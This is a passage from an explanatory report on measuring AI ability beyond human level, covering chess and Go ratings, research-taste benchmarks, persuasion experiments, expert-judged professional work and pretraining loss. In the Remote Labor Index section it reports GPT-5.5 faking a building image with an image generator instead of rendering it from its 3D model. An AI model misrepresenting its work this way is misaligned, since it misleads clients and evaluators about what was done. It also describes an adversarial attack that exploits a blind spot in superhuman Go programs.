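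I trust these numbers as a description of the models they come from, but the Llama models are all far below the 2026 frontier. A forecaster who adds another 10 or 14 points for each further order of magnitude relies on the assumed curve at levels where few tests could show it was wrong.

### People on the same scale

An ECI score doesn't show how a model compares with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add this by treating groups of people as if they were extra models and including their published benchmark scores in the calculation. It used Ho and colleagues' scale, on which its own version of the calculation put GPT-5 at 2.81:

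| Group | Estimated ability | Benchmark scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 |

By this measure, models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54 that year. The Policy Lab extended the trend in a straight line and forecast that AI will reach the top performer's level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

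The date depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, they would rise from GPT-5's score to 4.53 in about three years, reaching it in the second half of 2028.

The larger problem is that the 4.53 is based on only two people, who both scored 90%. One was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took the mathematics test MATH, and the other was a top player of GeoBench. Models have already passed the medallist, with scores of up to 99.2% on a 500-question selection from MATH. The high figure therefore probably comes largely from GeoBench, on which several models do much worse than their general ability predicts. If so, October 2027 is partly a forecast of when AI will get very good at recognizing places in pictures, and is weak evidence about when AI will overtake the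 best scientists.

The Policy Lab recommends treating the date with caution because it has so few human scores. It also warns that matching experts on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can do their jobs.

These results all come from mostly technical and scientific benchmarks. The Policy Lab removed eight of the 38, including several common-sense tests. When it put them back, the average human scored higher than both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

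This happened because the index measures how difficult a benchmark is for AI models. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Models have historically done poorly on such questions, so the formula treats a good score as a sign of high ability. Most of the skilled generalists' scores came from difficult technical tests such as GPQA Diamond, where they got 21.9%. Hardly any group had taken both kinds of test, so the calculation couldn't reflect that the generalists would also have done well on the everyday questions.

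The Policy Lab then guessed some of the missing scores. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than seemed right. The Policy Lab attributes the remaining error to having no scores for average people on the hard benchmarks. More data would help, but average people find SimpleBench easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while the scale is built from models with the opposite pattern, so no single number on it can describe these people.

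## Chess and Go programs: ratings that continue past the best humans

Board games offer a scale of ability that needs no answer key and no human grader. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the best-known one, and the US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. An Elo rating comes entirely from the results of games, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other:

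expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player's expected score follows the same logistic curve as before, with the opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. One unit of ability on the earlier curves equals about 174 Elo points.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Weaker player's points from 1,000 games |
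|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 100 | 64% | 360 |
| 400 | 91% | 91 |
| 800 | 99% | 10 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1 |

Human opponents soon become useless for measuring a superhuman program. Suppose one program is rated 1,200 points above the world champion and another 1,300 above. In 1,000 games against each, the champion would score about 1.0 against the first and 0.6 against the second. Ignoring draws, each program would have to play the champion about 31,000 times to tell which program was better, whereas about 50 games between the two programs would be enough.

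Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs in the world, and its developers say that rating it on a human scale has become almost impossible, because a person would have to keep playing it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. Manheim adds that a grandmaster who played such a program couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly superhuman.

Programs are rated by playing each other, and their ratings connect to human ones only through a chain of results. People played the programs of the 1990s and 2000s, those programs played slightly stronger ones, and so on. The Epoch Capabilities Index links easy and hard benchmarks in much the same way and, like Elo ratings, has no natural zero point.

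### From beginner to champion and beyond

The first complete chess program, from 1957, seems to have played at a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. AI Impacts took this figure from a chart whose sources it could not find (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). In 1983, the machine Belle reached 2250, a master's rating. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament in 1988 but lost both its games against Garry Kasparov a year later.

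IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. But one short match is weak evidence about which player has the higher rating. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess programs to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. No person has ever been rated above 2882. By this estimate, programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman.

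The top rating on the Swedish list had risen to 3586 when the list closed in 2023. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between chess programs, rates the September 2026 version of Stockfish 94 points above the June 2023 version.

Go programs took longer than chess programs to reach beginner level, then followed a similar path. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in May 2017, so programs took at least 30 years to cross the human range.

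Most of that time went on the lower part of the range. The Go program Zen played at a strong amateur level in 2011, only six years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. In chess, going from master level to better than any human took 23 years. A forecaster's estimate of how long AI takes to cross the human range therefore depends heavily on where the range starts.

AlphaGo's improvement also did not slow after it passed the best human players. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of 363 points in about five months. Chess programs took about eight years after 2006 to gain as many points on the Swedish list, although a point in chess is not equivalent to a point in Go.

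### What more compute bought

Games provide several measurements of the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. All of these measurements are historical, and none involves a language model.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 by rating and by the number of positions they examined. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, to plan the hardware they needed to beat Kasparov.

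The 242 points include gains from software that improved over the same decades. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran old and new versions of Stockfish at different speeds and attributed 30% to 50% of recent progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms. If the same split held for the whole period, a tenfold increase in compute alone added only about 70 to 120 points. This lower range is the better guide to the ability increment, because effective compute already counts better algorithms as extra compute.

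For Go, the historical record is too inconsistent to give a clean figure. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that one event in 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo's match in October 2015 used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The human opponents' ratings also came from national and online systems that differ considerably. Still, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) counts Go among the games in which ratings have risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

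In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones used AlphaZero, a training method in which a program starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had them play about 700 million games to rate them.

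On every board size, ten times the training compute added about 500 points. Jones's rule of thumb is that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the games. The odds are the same in a simple model where each player gets a number of random draws proportional to its compute and the highest draw wins. Jones suggests that a Hex program might have a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but treats the similarity to this model as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

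*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found the same kind of straight line in Connect Four and Pentago, two other board games, with similar slopes in both.

The chess figures mostly concern compute used during play, whereas Jones's 500 points come from compute used in training. The two can substitute for each other. In Hex, a program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search during the game. But Jones's figure is better evidence than the chess figures for forecasting what larger training runs will do, even though Hex is a much simpler game.

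### Whether the gain shrank at human level

A forecaster in the 1990s could have measured the gain per doubling among programs weaker than the champions and extended it upwards. Chess is one of the few fields where we can check how accurate that forecast would have been.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post, comes closest to a direct test. Its author took a single program, Stockfish 8, and repeatedly halved the number of positions it could examine per move. At each step, the slower copy played the faster one. The top rating of 3302 came from an established list of chess programs, and the losses at each halving gave the rest. Grouping the twelve steps in fours gives the following:

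| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

Four doublings of compute took Stockfish 8 from a strong club player's rating to nearly a world champion's, a gain of about 225 points per doubling. The next eight doublings added about 500 points, bringing it to 3302. At the earlier rate, they would have added 1,800 points and brought it to 4600.

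Human level probably had little to do with this decline, even though the decline seems to count against extending a trend past the best experts. The gain kept shrinking long after the program had passed the champions. It also shrank at different points for different programs. Houdini 3, another chess program, examined about four times as many positions per move as Stockfish 8 before its gain fell below 70 points per doubling. The 225-point baseline is also probably too high, because developers tune their programs for modern tournaments, where they can examine far more than a few thousand positions.

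The gains are also noisy, jumping from 86 to 277 points between neighbouring halvings. The overall decline is far too large to be noise, but the data can't show exactly where it began.

Later versions of Stockfish show a similar pattern. *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results, reports each version's rating gain from a 20% difference in thinking time in very fast games. The gain was 38 points for Stockfish 7 and 40 for Stockfish 11, which was 231 points stronger. It was only about 25 points for Stockfish 15, which was stronger by another 396 points. All of these versions were far better than any human, so the gain held steady for a while above human level and then fell.

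In Hex, the line ran straight from slightly better than random play until the programs reached perfect play, so it must have passed through the level of good human players without bending. Jones looked for sudden jumps that might mark a key insight and found none.

On the Swedish list, the top rating rose by 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006. At that rate after the crossover, it would have reached 3884 in 2023. The actual figure was 3586, so programs made about 70% of the predicted gain. This comparison is rough because the association changed its test computers only occasionally, which makes the yearly figures uneven. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, worth about four years of ordinary progress. It came in 2008, when the association switched to much faster machines.

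The long series that produced the figure of 242 points is less useful here because the source of its ratings changes in 2006, at almost exactly the point where a bend at human level would appear. From then on, its data come from championships in which only computers play.

None of this evidence points to a barrier at human level. It does show that the gain per doubling can become much smaller above that level, and that measurements taken below it would not have revealed how much smaller.

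### How draws shrink the scale

Part of the decline comes from the rating system. As play approaches perfection, the stronger player has fewer mistakes to exploit and more games end in draws. These draws pull the expected score towards 50% and narrow the gap between the players' ratings.

Stockfish's developers give the example of a match in which one program has 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. That program is clearly better, since it won more than nine times as often as it lost. But its score is 58.5%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of only 60 points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a lead of about 390 points.

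From balanced openings, top programs now draw nearly all their games against opponents of similar strength. In *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 gained 15 to 37 rating points from each doubling of its thinking time, and 75% to 89% of the games were drawn. If a perfect player won 5% of its games against today's best program and drew the rest, it would be rated only 17 points higher. Nobody knows how close programs are to perfect play. Jones could measure this distance in Hex only because the program MoHex plays perfectly on small boards.

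Testers reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions that favour one side and having the two programs swap sides. Even then, 63% of Pohl's games are draws. The choice of openings also changes the ratings. At the same speed, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points with one set of lopsided openings and by 72 with a more balanced set.

The Stockfish project also measures how much extra time the weaker program needs to draw level, which doesn't depend on Elo's formula. In games with about a minute per player, Stockfish 14 would need roughly 16 times as long as Stockfish 17. The 72-point Elo improvement was therefore equivalent to about 16 times the compute. This is a good way to measure improvements in software, but a forecaster can't use it to predict the effect of more compute, because it already expresses ability in units of compute.

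### Ratings from separate lists

Ratings are also valid only among players who are connected by games. Four lists from 2026 give the same program, Stockfish 18, very different numbers:

| List | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|
| CCRL, Fischer random chess | 4093 |
| Pohl | 3875 |
| CCRL, Chess324 | 3829 |
| CEGT | 3612 |

The CCRL figures come from Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, and the CEGT figure from Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*. The lists each fix their scale differently, and they also differ in their opponents, time limits and starting positions. The two CCRL lists cover variants of chess in which the pieces start in shuffled places. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 to 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because there are no realistic human ratings at this level.

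Subtracting the human record of 2882 from these figures would put Stockfish 18 730 to 1,211 points above the best human, so Elo points don't give a precise measure of how superhuman it is. Differences within one list are much more reliable. Pohl finds that Stockfish 19 is 30 points stronger than Stockfish 18, while Stockfish's release notes list a gain of up to 44.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weaker players

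An Elo rating is a single number, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. Jones points out that this fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings predict nothing. It usually holds in chess and Go, but researchers have found an exception in Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program learned to make KataGo form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group while KataGo still evaluated it as safe. This strategy worked even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, then learned to use the strategy without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

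KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it. A new attacker won 56% of its games against the retrained KataGo, which searched 65,536 positions per move. Ratings based only on those games would put the attacker 42 Elo points above KataGo.

KataGo was still far better than human champions at ordinary Go. Its rating accurately reflected its results against its usual opponents, and none of them had been looking for this weakness. More games against the same opponents would have made the rating more precise but would not have exposed the problem. A rating can therefore show that a system is superhuman on average without revealing a flaw that a person can learn to exploit.

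### What carries over to other work

Ratings can keep rising past the best humans partly because the rules of a game decide who won, so nobody has to understand the moves. Repeating games also takes little time and computing. Jones's evaluation took about 100 hours of computing on graphics cards, and Pohl needs five days to play 3,000 long games, which is enough to measure a program's rating to within about nine points. Finally, a program always has an opponent close to its own level, even if it is only an earlier version of itself, so the test gets harder as programs improve and no expert has to write harder questions.

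Some other work has these features to a degree. One AI system can attack a computer network while another defends it, or two can negotiate over a price, and the outcome shows which did better. Such contests are harder to repeat than chess games, and a system with a high rating could still have a weakness like KataGo's. Most work in research, medicine and management has no opponent. A judge could still compare two systems' results on the same job and pick the better one, and the Elo formula would turn these picks into ratings. But if the judge could not tell two superhuman answers apart, the systems would get about the same rating however much they differed.

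Even in chess, a rating does not show how much the extra ability matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that a fixed Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute can also be written as a power law, if strength is defined so that a player who is ten times as strong has ten times the odds of winning. Every 400 Elo points then multiplies strength by ten. In Hex, ten times the training compute multiplies strength by about 18.

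By this measure, each tenfold increase in compute adds more strength than the last, but it soon adds almost nothing to a program's results against people. If a program already rated 1,200 points above the world champion gains another 400, it becomes ten times as strong by this measure, while its expected score against the champion rises from 99.9% to 99.99%.

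## Research, persuasion and professional work: scores taken from results and from judges

Most research and professional work has neither an opponent nor an answer key. Evaluators can still score it by measuring what it achieves, such as how fast a program runs or how much money a charity raises, or by asking experts how good it is. Scores based on results can keep rising after a system has passed the best experts, as long as better results are possible. Expert ratings cover many more kinds of work, but they can measure progress beyond the best experts only if the raters can recognize work better than their own.

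### Research scored by its results

Research taste is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the experimental part of this ability in AI research. They keep their eight tasks secret so that nobody can train on them, but they published a similar task that they did not use. In it, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The score is that model's error when it predicts new text, so nobody has to judge the selection itself.

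The system under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip or after 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and at least two attempted each task. The experts had the same limits and coding agent, but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

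The main measure is the compute multiplier. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the calculation takes the final score of the weaker attempt and looks up when the stronger one first reached it:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours to reach that score / model's computing hours to reach it

The weaker attempt counts as having used all 40 hours. If the model reached the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Each model makes six attempts at every task, and its overall multiplier is a geometric mean.

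Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 (1.7) and GPT-6 Astra (1.6) also outperformed the experts, but their intervals include 1, so their leads could be due to chance. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Final scores differ much less. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1, Opus 5.5 averages 1.14. This measure doubles only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both figures come from the same attempts. They are compatible if the later hours of an attempt improve the score only slightly, because a small lead at the end can then correspond to a large saving in compute.

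The ability increment depends heavily on which of the two measures is used. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a tenfold increase now multiplies compute efficiency by 16 but the final score by only about 1.8. The factor of 16 rests on less than a year of data. Compute efficiency is more useful for forecasting the speed of AI research, because a lab whose experiments need half the compute can run twice as many. The final score is a better guide to how much a single project will achieve.

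### Measuring beyond the best attempt

Comparing every model directly with the experts would create a ceiling. Suppose two models match the expert's final score after 10 hours. One then stops improving, while the other doubles the score. Both would get a multiplier of 4, because the calculation excludes everything after the tenth hour.

Jaffe and Sherburn use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points in addition to the human experts. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then convert the result to a scale on which the experts score 1. If Opus 5.0 is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts and a later model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the later model scores 2.6. Chess ratings connect modern programs to human players through a similar chain. The experts are needed only to set the 1 on the scale, and new references can extend it. But the ratio between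 two references varies up to ninefold from task to task, so each link adds uncertainty.

The position of 1 is also somewhat arbitrary. Each task had an average of three experts, and the best attempt would probably have been better with more. On the other hand, the calculation favours the experts by comparing their best attempt with the average of the model's attempts.

Every task has a best achievable result, however capable the researcher. For example, no selection of training text can make language completely predictable. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks so that this limit is far beyond what the experts achieved. They also estimated such a limit directly in a side experiment, which asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of them and from earlier results. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.61, in units of the typical change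 between consecutive scores. They then repeated 24 experiments nine times each and found that chance variation alone accounts for an error of at least 0.21. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, which shows roughly how much room for improvement is left without relying on any human score.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a research problem worth solving, and its scoring program gives quick, reliable feedback that researchers at the frontier rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had been able to see the rule.

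None of the 540 model solutions that the researchers classified contained a new structural idea, and none of the experts' final solutions did either. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that models have become very efficient at adapting known methods, but little evidence about whether they can invent new ones. A system that invented a much better method could still get credit for it, because the score doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the idea.

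### Comparing people who use different models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that calculates a similar ratio for people working with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

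Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, and people willing to do so have become hard to find. METR had earlier found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down by 20% in early 2025. When it began a new experiment that August, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably makes the measured benefit of AI too small, because the developers who decline may be the ones who benefit most (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The researchers also had trouble measuring the time spent on a task when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

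Comparing two models avoids the need for unaided workers, and evaluators could repeat the comparison with each new model. But if people with one model are 1.8 times as fast as people with another, we still don't know how much faster either group is than people without AI. The pilot also used only one task, and hardware limits how good the result can be. Once the program runs as fast as the hardware allows, a better model can help people reach that speed sooner but can't make the program any faster.

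### Persuasion measured in opinions and donations

Experimenters can measure persuasion within minutes, in units that don't depend on expert performance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers assigned participants at random and did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

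The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policy issues. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with the control group:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | none | 4.7 |
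| Professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | about three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, after coaching | about eight more hours, with access to the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | instructions to rely on facts | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points.

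The advantage came largely from speed and volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Whether the AI counts as superhuman therefore depends on the measure. A campaign hiring a persuader cares about the total effect, but the tie gives no evidence that the AI's individual sentences are more persuasive than a champion debater's.

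The fourth experiment measured real donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is much better established.

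Researchers could compare two much stronger systems in the same way, even if no human persuader came close to either. But the rating scale stops at 100 and the donation at £1, so somebody who rates a proposal at 80 can move up by at most 20 points. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 among those whose initial agreement was fairly high. Hackenburg and colleagues think the lack of room explains part of this difference. A larger bonus or a less popular proposal would leave more room to measure gains, but people's willingness to change their minds may also have a limit, so persuasion could be a task that leaves little room for improvement above human level.

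The effects also shrank with time. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Scores taken right after the conversation are therefore a poor measure of lasting influence, which takes most of a year to measure. By then, developers have released newer models.

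Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. This is a reason for caution about using people as judges. If experts have similar trouble with long, confident reports outside their own knowledge, they could give high marks to bad work by a very persuasive AI.

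### Experts who compare AI work with human work

Much professional work has no result that anyone can measure quickly. A legal memo or a business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and may do so for reasons unrelated to its quality. Evaluators usually rely on experts to judge such work. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experienced professionals compare an AI system's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The system's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

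A win rate stops at 100%, and it can stop earlier if the graders make mistakes. Suppose each grader recognizes the better piece of work with probability q, independently of the other graders, and there are no ties. Two graders then agree with this probability:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

GDPval's human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If their errors are independent, each grader picks the better work about 82% of the time, so a system whose work was always better than the professional's would win only about 82% of the comparisons. The ceiling could be higher, since large differences in quality are easier to see than small ones. It could also be lower if the graders share a blind spot, because they would then agree on the same mistakes.

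Even with perfect graders, the score would still measure AI work against that of human professionals. The human work does not improve, so once a system almost always wins, later systems can barely score higher. Comparing AI systems with each other avoids this problem only while the graders can still tell which work is better.

The Remote Labor Index, a test built on freelance projects, is much further from its ceiling. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the original freelancer's. They accepted a combined 3.3% of the work from four earlier systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models do visibly better, with more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and that Claude Fable 5 is the strongest of them.

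Judges have to inspect this kind of work closely. On one of these projects, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a building, but it had faked the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture would have overrated the work.

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and inspects them as a client would. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it matched the 3.3% that human judges had given the four earlier systems. Its estimates for two newer models were then far too high. A judge calibrated to be accurate on average for one group of systems can therefore be badly wrong about slightly better ones.

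The Center for AI Safety treats the human verdicts as correct, which is reasonable while most AI work has obvious faults. If the models were better than the human judges, the same disagreement between human and AI judges would be much harder to interpret, because the AI judge might have scored the work too high or might have detected something the people missed.

Anthropic built another test based on expert opinion, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE). It has 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The test focuses on pairs where the experts agree. An individual expert picks the preferred proposal about 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 does so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

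TASTE covers the choice of research projects, which TasteVal leaves out. But TASTE can't show that a model chooses better than the experts. If a model correctly predicted that an unpopular proposal would lead to an important discovery, TASTE would mark its answer wrong. Scoring the choice by results would require carrying out both projects, possibly for years, and then deciding which achieved more. Kinniment and colleagues faced the same difficulty with METR's judgment tasks, where METR's own researchers had to score the evaluations that models designed.

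Expert opinion of a working method can also differ from the results the method produces. In the TasteVal attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A reviewer who saw only the lab notes would probably have preferred the humans, yet Fable 5.1's average result was slightly better than the best expert's.

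### Better work that looks wrong

Manheim's example of cancers that only an AI system can see shows how a weaker grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose 1,000 people have scans and 100 of them have cancer, but radiologists can see only 80 of the cancers. System A finds exactly those 80. System B finds the same 80 and 15 of the hidden ones, without any false alarms. The radiologists' labels serve as the answer key:

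| System | Agreement with radiologists | Apparent false alarms | Cancers actually found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 | 80 of 100 |
| B | 985 of 1,000 | 15 | 95 of 100 |

System A gets a perfect score for copying the radiologists, and System B loses points for each of the 15 hidden cancers it found. Hiring more radiologists would not help, because none of them can see any of the 20 hidden cancers.

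Later diagnoses can settle many of these cases, though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check them. Hospitals have old scans from people whose later diagnoses are already known, so evaluators could run both systems on these scans and score them against those diagnoses without waiting for new patients.

Even then, the outcomes are imperfect. Some patients move away or die of something else, and some small cancers never grow enough for a doctor to notice, so System B would still lose points for finding them.

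Old records are much less useful for judging treatments, because they show only what happened after the treatments doctors chose. If a system recommends a drug that no doctor would have prescribed in that situation, the records contain no comparable patients.

A randomized trial could show whether the system's choices are better by giving half of the patients the treatment it recommends and the other half the treatment their doctors prefer. However, the doctors and an ethics committee would have to approve treatments that look wrong to them, and the results could take years. Evaluators could start with cases where doctors disagree, since either choice would be acceptable to some of them. Good results there would be a reason to try the system's stranger recommendations, but would not prove them right.

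Outcomes can also fail to show a system's ability when people restrict what it may do. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which already have fewer accidents than human drivers. Their accident count can't fall below zero, and they have to obey the speed limit, so their record doesn't show whether they could drive safely at speeds that would be dangerous for a person. Testing this would put passengers at risk, whereas a bad experiment in TasteVal wastes only a few hours of computing.

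## Pretraining loss: a measure with no human reference

In the sample task from TasteVal, the score is a small language model's error when it predicts new text. AI developers track the same quantity, called pretraining loss, for their largest models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Developers then train the resulting base model further, largely with reinforcement learning, so that it can reason and do useful work.

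Measuring loss takes no exam writer, opponent or judge, because each prediction is scored against the token that actually comes next in the test text.

### How the number is calculated

A base model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the correct one and calculate −ln p. The average over all T tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity:

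log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here are invented probabilities for two models, starting after the word "I":

| Correct next token | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 16% | 1.83 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |

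Perplexity is e raised to this average. Model A has a perplexity of 10 and model B has a perplexity of 5. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

With logarithms to base 2, the same sum gives the number of bits needed to store the text (Greene 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token that it gave 1/8 takes three, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor and says he thinks progress on better compressors is the key to understanding progress in AI.

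### No human ceiling, but a floor

Language models passed people on this measure years ago. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked people to guess the next token of a text and, in a second experiment, to judge which of two tokens was more likely. In both experiments, people did worse than even GPT-3 Ada, one of the smallest versions of GPT-3. That model was far too weak to do professional work, so a model can be superhuman at predicting text without being superhuman at anything the text is about.

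A predictor isn't limited to the level of the people who wrote most of the text. For example, chemists measure a compound's melting point with an instrument and then report it in a paper. A model that predicts the number has to work it out from the description of the compound, which the chemists may have been unable to do.

Loss does have a floor, because some of what comes next is unpredictable. In a record of fair coin tosses, even a perfect predictor gives the correct result a probability of 50% each time, so its loss can't average less than 0.69. Ordinary text mixes predictable tokens with arbitrary ones, such as the name of a character who has just appeared. The formulas that developers use to plan large training runs often separate the two parts:

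loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

A and α are constants estimated from smaller runs. Suppose a model's loss is 0.30 above the floor and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining gap. The next three increases lower the loss by about 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, although each closes the same share of the gap.

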